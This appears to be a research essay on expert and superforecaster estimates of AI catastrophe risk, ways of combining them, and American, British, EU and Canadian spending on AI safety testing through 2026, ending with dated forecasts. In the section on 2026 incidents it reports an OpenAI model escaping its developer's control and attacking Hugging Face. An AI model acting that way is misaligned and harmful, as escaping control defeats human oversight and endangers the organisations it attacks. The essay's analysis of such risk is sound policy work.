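The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the argument. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a median of 20% for the concerned group, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

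### How forecasters moved in 2026

The best evidence that forecasts have changed comes from LEAP, because the same people answered twice. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both rounds. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

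Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, also moved. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, and every one who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In 2025, almost all the changes had been to later dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates only slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the spring, LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

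Earlier dates do not necessarily mean more danger, but LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If those estimates are right and progress must be either rapid or slow, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% raises the chance of a catastrophe from 3.6% to 6%.

### The same numbers over ten years

The table converts the main estimates to ten-year chances, counting from the year of each survey and assuming the yearly chance is constant.

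| Source and event | As stated | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study: dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 21.5% in 5 years | 38% |
| LEAP experts: AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by the end of 2050 | 33% |
| 2022 AI experts: AI kills over 10% of people | 12% by 2100 | 1.6% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: AI kills over 10% of people | 10% by 2100 | 1.4% |
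| 2023 AI researchers: extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% |
| 2022 AI experts: extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| 2022 superforecasters: over 10% of people | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress: over 10% of people | 2% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| 2022 superforecasters: extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% |

The top figure is nearly 800 times the bottom one. Much of the range comes from how the event is defined. The superforecasters thought AI killing more than a tenth of humanity was about six times as likely as extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, "existential catastrophe" included a collapse lasting at least a million years, according to a researcher on the project (Jhrosenberg, *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*). When the institute asked instead about more than 60% of people dying within five years, the sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1% and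 the concerned group's from 20% to 32%.

Assuming a constant yearly chance makes the estimates easier to compare, but LEAP's answers don't fit that assumption. Its slow-progress estimates work out at about 0.2% per decade up to 2030 and more than twice that rate over the following 20 years. A government planning for the next decade would need an estimate for that decade, but most surveys have asked about 2100 or given no date.

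Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the median date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In a later survey, University College London researchers asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That result is compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can think extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation. That survey had a response rate of only 4%.

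Survey organisers can misread their own questions. In its first LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented some answers as the chance of slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

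### How well the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but many of the people who made those forecasts also forecast AI's progress. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks by 2025, according to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*. The AI experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more, despite their better records in other fields.

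LEAP's experts disagree widely about progress too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

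Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they overshot on at least one benchmark. Success in predicting test scores is also weak evidence that someone can judge how societies would respond to a dangerous system. The results so far give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates just because of their general record, or the AI experts' high ones just because they know the technology.

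### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, starts with a political argument. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that an expert's opinion is not enough when the expert cannot explain the number.

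Narayanan and Kapoor go through the ways a forecaster could justify a probability estimate. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as drivers in the same city. Human extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither reveals much about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact, which nobody has seen, because small impacts are common and physics connects their size to their frequency, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

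A forecaster's track record is almost useless for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet their scores would barely differ, because they disagree only about the few events with a true chance below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. That assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck would affect them equally and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than any tournament asks for.

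They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. Participants may also copy one another. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

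Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that AI risk has no clear "do nothing" case to measure against. An asteroid estimate gives the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business. Saeri and colleagues tried to supply such a case by asking experts about two scenarios, but they described the safeguards so briefly that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

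### Acting on expert judgement

Governments already rely on probabilities elicited from experts for other hazards. Since 1997 American nuclear regulators have used a procedure developed by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to estimate earthquake risk at reactor sites. Experts assign weights to competing models of the faults and the shaking, and analysts average the results. Expert weights also go into the hazard maps behind American building codes. Experts still disagree. Their estimates for Memphis differed by a factor of up to a thousand, but the city had to choose a building code anyway.

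Earthquake forecasting is only a partial precedent for AI forecasting. Earthquake experts weigh models based on measured faults and recorded shaking, and frequent small earthquakes test parts of those models every year. AI forecasters have to create the models as well as weigh them. The precedent therefore supports using judgement to fill gaps in evidence more strongly than it supports using judgement alone.

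In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman argued that everyone who discusses the future makes forecasts, and that vague words hide them. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Numerical forecasts also make changes of opinion visible. Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Two days before the second forecast, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. However, invasions have many precedents, so this success is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are accurate.

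Leaving the probability out of an analysis has the same effect as setting it to zero, which was Robinson's objection when the EPA stopped putting a money value on cleaner air. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government action, through policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. That advice is sound for cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would break even by removing about 3% of the ten-year extinction risk implied by the superforecasters' median, so the decision doesn't require an exact probability. The decision does depend on the probability for a policy that would cost several percent of GDP or stop AI development, and there Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is much harder to avoid.

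### Combining experts who disagree

An official who wants one figure has to combine the answers. The simplest ways are the median, which is the middle answer, and the mean. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which they calculate by converting each probability into odds (5% becomes 1 to 19), multiplying the odds of all *n* people together, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back to a probability. The table shows the result of each method for five invented experts, and how it changes when one answer at a time is changed.

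| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean of a set of estimates depends mostly on the highest ones. The geometric mean responds strongly to anyone very confident that nothing will happen, and the median is not affected by how extreme the estimates at either end are. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that means mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. The contest Bates had entered was for arguments that the figure should be below 7% or above 35%. In discussion of the paper, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

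If the experts are all equally likely to be right, the simple mean of their answers is the better average for estimating expected loss, because it fully counts the losses expected if those who gave high answers are right. But if the high answers come from people who misuse probabilities or who joined the survey because they were alarmed, a budget based on the mean will include their errors.

Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability doesn't distinguish randomness from ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, and could be as high as 4/6 if all three unseen faces have stars. Lohn calls the 1/6 "belief" and the 4/6 "plausibility", and would ask experts how strong the evidence is both for and against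 a catastrophe.

The answers can change the combined result completely. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each means that the remaining 85% or 80% is evidence against one, a method called Dempster's rule drops the cases in which they contradict each other and compares what is left:

(0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 4.2%.

If each expert means only that they don't know about the rest, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. Yager's rule instead treats contradictions between experts as ignorance. Applied to the 4.2% case, it gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. AI experts mostly read the same papers, so they are not really independent. Lohn recommends a form of averaging in that case, but concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

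The choice of whom to ask affects expected loss more than the choice between median and mean. The last column of the next table multiplies the yearly chance by 340 million Americans. It counts permanent disempowerment as death, which overstates the loss if people would survive it.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected American deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI researchers, mean (14.4% in 100 years) | 0.16% | 528,000 |
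| 2023 AI researchers, median (5% in 100 years) | 0.051% | 174,000 |
| 2022 AI experts, median (3% by 2100) | 0.039% | 133,000 |
| 2022 superforecasters, median (0.38% by 2100) | 0.0049% | 17,000 |

Compared with the researchers' median, their mean gives an expected loss three times as high, and the superforecasters' median gives one a tenth as high. Even the superforecasters' estimate is within the range of expected deaths from a pandemic on Covid's scale, which is 12,000 to 40,000 a year.

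## Public spending on AI risk, and what the other risks predict

Even on the superforecasters' low estimate, AI causes about as many expected American deaths a year as a pandemic on Covid's scale. For 2026, Congress voted $3.7 billion for ASPR, the main agency for pandemics, but no more than $10 million for the federal office that tests advanced AI systems.

### Five predictions

The record on asteroids, pandemics, earthquakes, blackouts and terrorism suggests how governments will pay for protection against AI.

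- They will fund detection and testing first, with small and steady sums, and pay for prevention much later. NASA had been searching for large asteroids for 24 years when it first tried to move one.
- Spending will jump after a visible event and then decline. The American medical stockpile's budget rose and fell in this way around the 2009 influenza pandemic.
- Governments will move costs to private firms by mandate, as they do with building owners and power companies.
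- Budgets will follow a responsible agency more than expected loss. Counterterrorism has powerful agencies and gets thousands of times as much per expected death as pandemics.
- Governments will do more when a probability comes from counts or physical models. Dutch engineers could calculate the best height for a dike because they had decades of tide records.

These patterns come from other hazards, but much of the record on AI already existed by late 2026, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

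### The American budget

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It tests AI models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but companies take part voluntarily.

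CAISI's 2026 appropriation was the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The table compares it with the larger sums that officials, legislators and a think tank have proposed.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million | Requested in spring 2026 |
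| House bill H.R. 9363, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved by a committee in June 2026 |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Offered and withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Think tank's estimate for all of CAISI's tasks | $84 million | Proposal only |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the request as an increase from $11.0 million. Its listed purposes include testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also faster innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI.

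H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million a year "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for a study of CAISI's powers and funding. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a separate bill on AI standards in February.

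The bills that would provide money would provide less. The House committee's bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million for 2027, slightly less than the White House asked for and, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. If CAISI got its full $28 million from that sum, other NIST research would have to shrink further.

The Senate committee's draft came out in November. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee expresses general support for NIST's work on AI and other strategic fields. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* finds that the Senate bills keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels.

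Neither bill is likely to settle the matter soon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend stopgap funding from 11 December to 19 March 2027. Agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate under a stopgap, so CAISI would be funded at $10 million a year for almost half the fiscal year.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the head of NIST was running the center as acting director and that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

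### Britain, the European Union and Canada

The British government started earlier and with more money. In 2023 it gave £100 million to a task force that became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the institute's budget in 2026, which implies $80 million, or roughly £60 million. The institute employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

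In October 2026, ahead of the annual Budget, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period the money covers. It would raise the institute's budget by about two-thirds, to £100 million a year, if spread over three years, and would triple the budget if spent in one.

The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million going to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million to surveillance and medical products against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and they make the laboratory partly dependent on firms whose models another public body tests.

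The European Union relies mainly on a mandate. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, started with about €46.5 million, taken from existing programmes. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million over three years for outside experts to help test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

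Canada announced an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The institute's funding was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of it for computing power.

### Money for safety and money for other things

Governments describe many kinds of spending as AI security. Some of it protects against catastrophes, but more goes to ordinary cyber defence, competition with China or support for industry.

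| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | Testing advanced models |
| US: NIST's other AI work, 2026 | At least $45 million | Measurement and standards |
| US: export-control bureau, 2026 | $235 million | Keeping technology from adversaries |
| US: AI in federal science | $5 billion | Faster research |
| UK: AI Security Institute, extra | £120 million | Testing advanced models and safety research |
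| UK: AI biosecurity | £165 million | Detecting and treating dangerous diseases |
| UK: cyber defence | £130 million | Finding weaknesses and blocking attacks |
| UK: Sovereign AI Fund, extra | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |

NIST must spend at least $55 million of its 2026 budget on AI work, with up to $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge 500 times as large as that $10 million.

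In the British package, £285 million of the £475 million in the table could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. This is a generous count, because the biosecurity money also covers natural diseases and would be useful even without AI. Only £120 million, about a quarter of the total, pays for work on the AI systems themselves.

Cyber defence is harder to classify. A cyberattack could black out a region for weeks, and a model that escapes its developer's control would probably do so by breaking into computers. But most attacks are much smaller thefts and disruptions, and governments would pay for protection against them anyway.

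### AI beside the other four risks

The next table adds AI to the comparison of American public spending per expected death. The AI row uses the median estimates of the 2022 superforecasters and the 2023 AI researchers, and counts only CAISI's budget.

| Risk | Expected American deaths a year | Public spending a year | Public spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: extinction or permanent disempowerment | 17,000 to 174,000 | $10 million | $57 to $590 |
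| Pandemic on Covid's scale | 12,000 to 40,000 | $3.7 billion | $93,000 to $308,000 |
| Great earthquake | 36 to 62 | $150 million | $2.4 million to $4.2 million |
| Long grid failure | 5 to 140 | $2.1 billion | $15 million to $420 million |
| Asteroid impact | 3.8 | $297 million | $78 million |

Spending required by law adds little to the AI figure so far. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, which costs them little compared with their other spending. The companies probably spend more on safety research than any government does, but no federal rule requires them to.

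The AI row is the least reliable because its probabilities come only from people's judgement, but even large errors would not close the gap. If federal agencies spent 100 times CAISI's budget on AI safety, the AI figure would still be at most $59,000, below the lowest pandemic figure. If the superforecasters' median were 1,000 times too high, the AI figure would rise to about $590,000, above the pandemic range but less than a quarter of the lowest earthquake figure.

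Britain spends far more per person than the United States. The superforecasters' estimate implies about 3,400 expected British deaths a year, so £60 million comes to roughly £18,000 per expected death. This is about 40 times the American figure on the same estimate, but still much less than the United States spends per expected death from pandemics.

Low public spending on AI risk does not show how much governments should add. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP, about $310 billion a year, is roughly 11,000 times the $28 million requested for CAISI. At $14.2 million per life, $310 billion would have to prevent about 21,800 expected American deaths a year to justify its cost. The superforecasters' extinction estimate implies only 17,000 a year, so on that estimate the spending would fail a benefit-cost test even if it removed the whole risk. On the AI researchers' median estimate, it would have to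 remove an eighth of the risk to pass.

Smaller budgets are much easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI over ten years would have to prevent about 70 expected deaths a year, or 1 in 240 of the 17,000 implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. The $28 million requested for CAISI would have to prevent two a year, and nobody has measured whether it would. Testing saves lives only if a company or government acts on the results, just as an asteroid catalogue saves lives only if someone can deflect an asteroid.

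### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but people could now read in the news about a danger that experts had previously only predicted.

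American officials reacted within days. At a House hearing on 22 July, Obernolte cited the attack as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). CAISI's budget was still $10 million in November.

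The British package came three months after OpenAI's disclosure. In *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News linked the package to the incidents, which it said had put pressure on governments to act.

A visible disaster can't explain the decision to more than double CAISI's budget, because the White House asked for the $28 million before the summer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks officials prepared the request even before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the spring. Both models were much better than earlier ones at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. After those releases, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, but NIST was still presenting the same $28 million request in June.

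The institute's budget had been roughly flat, so Britain's £120 million is a clear break from the trend. Its timing fits a reaction to the incidents but doesn't prove one. The government would have announced a Budget in the autumn anyway, it had a different chancellor from the year before, and the AI minister had recently joined the cabinet. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan gave another reason for taking the danger seriously, the "extraordinary predictions" of AI companies and their employees.

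Comparing the two countries doesn't isolate the effect either. Healy and Malhotra could compare flooded counties with dry ones, but news of the AI incidents reached every government at the same time. The American budget calendar also differs. The White House normally sends its main budget request early in the year, so the first one written after the incidents is due in early 2027.

The calendar only partly explains the lack of emergency money for AI testing, because the White House could have asked for it that autumn. On 12 November the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. A nationwide halt to flights followed the next day, and by 17 November the request had grown to $50.1 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. The $20 billion increase is 2,000 times CAISI's budget.

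### How the predictions did

| Prediction | United States | Britain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady sums for testing before prevention | $10 million a year for three years | Mostly testing, but £100 million at the start | Mostly right |
| A jump after a visible event, then a decline | No new money by November | £120 million more within about three months | Right for Britain, wrong so far for the US; decline untested |
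| Costs moved to firms by mandate | A voluntary pact, and laws in some states | A promise to legislate | Right for the EU and California only |
| Budgets follow an agency, not expected loss | Weak agency, small budget | Strong agency, larger budget | Right, but the cause is unclear |
| More money where the probability comes from counts | Much more for pandemics than for AI | Biosecurity and cyber defence got most of the new safety money | Mostly right |

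Britain's first £100 million for AI risk is the clearest exception to the pattern of starting small. The government committed it in 2023, before any serious incident, and it was more than 25 times NASA's annual spending on asteroid searches in the years after Congress set the 2005 target. The government then spent a smaller amount on prevention, including a £15 million fund, launched with partners in 2025, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Prevention therefore followed testing by only two years, a much shorter gap than for asteroids.

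Mandates have a mixed record because they work only if someone can check compliance. The collapsed buildings in Türkiye showed this for earthquake codes. Narayan made a similar argument using Britain's factory laws, which achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, initially four for thousands of mills. The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI firms but modest funds for testing their models, while Britain has testers but had not yet passed an AI law.

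A strong agency may help win a larger budget, because an established institute with more than a hundred technical experts can write a convincing plan for spending £120 million more easily than an office without a permanent head. But the British government set up a strong institute because ministers already cared about the risk, so their concern may explain both the institute and its budget. The better evidence is that American spending does not follow expected loss. Even the lowest survey estimate would justify many times CAISI's budget if testing removed only a tiny fraction of the danger.

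The prediction about counted risks is also hard to separate from the incidents. Cyberattacks and disease outbreaks have long records, and together they got £295 million of the British package, compared with £120 million for the institute. The incidents may have made part of the AI risk a counted one too, because officials can now point to break-ins by AI models, though they still have no count of catastrophes.

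### Why the predictions might fail

Some people expect AI to attract money on the scale of defence because it involves adversaries. The growth of American counterterrorism spending after the 2001 attacks supports this view. Spending on export controls already fits part of this pattern. The Senate Appropriations Committee would give the bureau that enforces them $414.2 million in 2027, according to its Republican members' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 76% more than in 2026, an increase about 18 times CAISI's budget.

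But the bureau's job is to keep advanced technology away from rivals, which does nothing to make American models safer. An adversary gives a government reason to fear AI, but also to build it faster. Defence-scale spending is therefore likely to go to military AI, computer chips and cyber defence, with little for keeping AI systems under control. Because the intelligence director is in charge of the new task force, some safety work may also move into classified budgets and not appear in the public accounts.

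Another forecast is that commercial interests will hold spending down. AI companies have much to lose from strict rules, and the American government has largely left them to police themselves. But OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. In an April letter, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association, but none of the largest AI developers. They presented testing as a way to build public trust and keep the country's technological lead.

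A company can benefit from a government test that reassures its customers and costs it little. Commercial opposition therefore explains the lack of federal mandates much better than it explains a $10 million testing budget. That opposition could grow if test results started to delay product releases.

The remaining explanation, that there is too little to buy, is partly right about very large sums, because no one has published a plan for spending $310 billion a year on AI safety. It does not explain a budget as low as $10 million. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and about $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, counting half of a two-year, $10 million government loan.

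IFP built the $84 million from staff numbers.

| CAISI's work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contracts, managers and support staff | About $32 million |

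At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if it spent nothing on computing. IFP judged that work on hidden weaknesses in models could use many more staff before returns diminished. But hiring is a tighter limit than the budget because, as Kratsios told the House hearing, experts can easily earn more in the private sector. A jump to $1 billion might therefore achieve little in the first year.

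IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. That looks too high, because Britain's £60 million is about 0.005% of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of about $7 trillion in federal spending is around $320 million. The lower figure is still 32 times CAISI's budget.

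### Forecasts to check

The chances below are judgements based on how governments have treated the other hazards and on the bills introduced and promises made by early December 2026. American fiscal years end on 30 September and British ones on 31 March.

| Country | Forecast | Date to check | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | CAISI gets between $10 million and $30 million for fiscal year 2027 | 30 September 2027 | 85% |
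| US | The White House requests at least $28 million for CAISI for 2028 | 30 June 2027 | 70% |
| US | A federal law makes developers test or contain their most advanced models, with penalties | 31 December 2027 | 20% |
| US | Congress votes at least $1 billion for one year of unclassified work on testing and controlling AI | 30 September 2028 | 5% |
| UK | The AI Security Institute spends at least £80 million in 2027–28 | 31 December 2028 | 75% |
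| UK | The government introduces a bill with binding safety duties for developers of the most advanced models | 31 December 2027 | 50% |
| UK | The institute's budget for 2029–30 is lower, after inflation, than its spending in 2027–28 | 31 March 2030 | 40% |

The range for CAISI's 2027 budget starts at $10 million because a full-year stopgap funding bill would probably leave the budget unchanged. It ends just above the White House request, which appropriators seldom exceed for an office this small. A budget above $100 million would be strong evidence that the incidents led Congress to spend more, and that a weak agency can still get a large budget.

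The British forecasts are more uncertain because nobody outside the government knows how it will spread the £120 million. Britain also chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister has made AI a central focus of that year. This gives ministers a reason to maintain the funding and publish a bill, but that reason disappears in 2028. If the institute's budget follows the pattern of the American stockpile's, it will start to fall within about three years of the last alarming event. In that case, the chance of a decline by 2029–30 would be well above 40% without further incidents. Another serious incident before then would probably prevent a decline.
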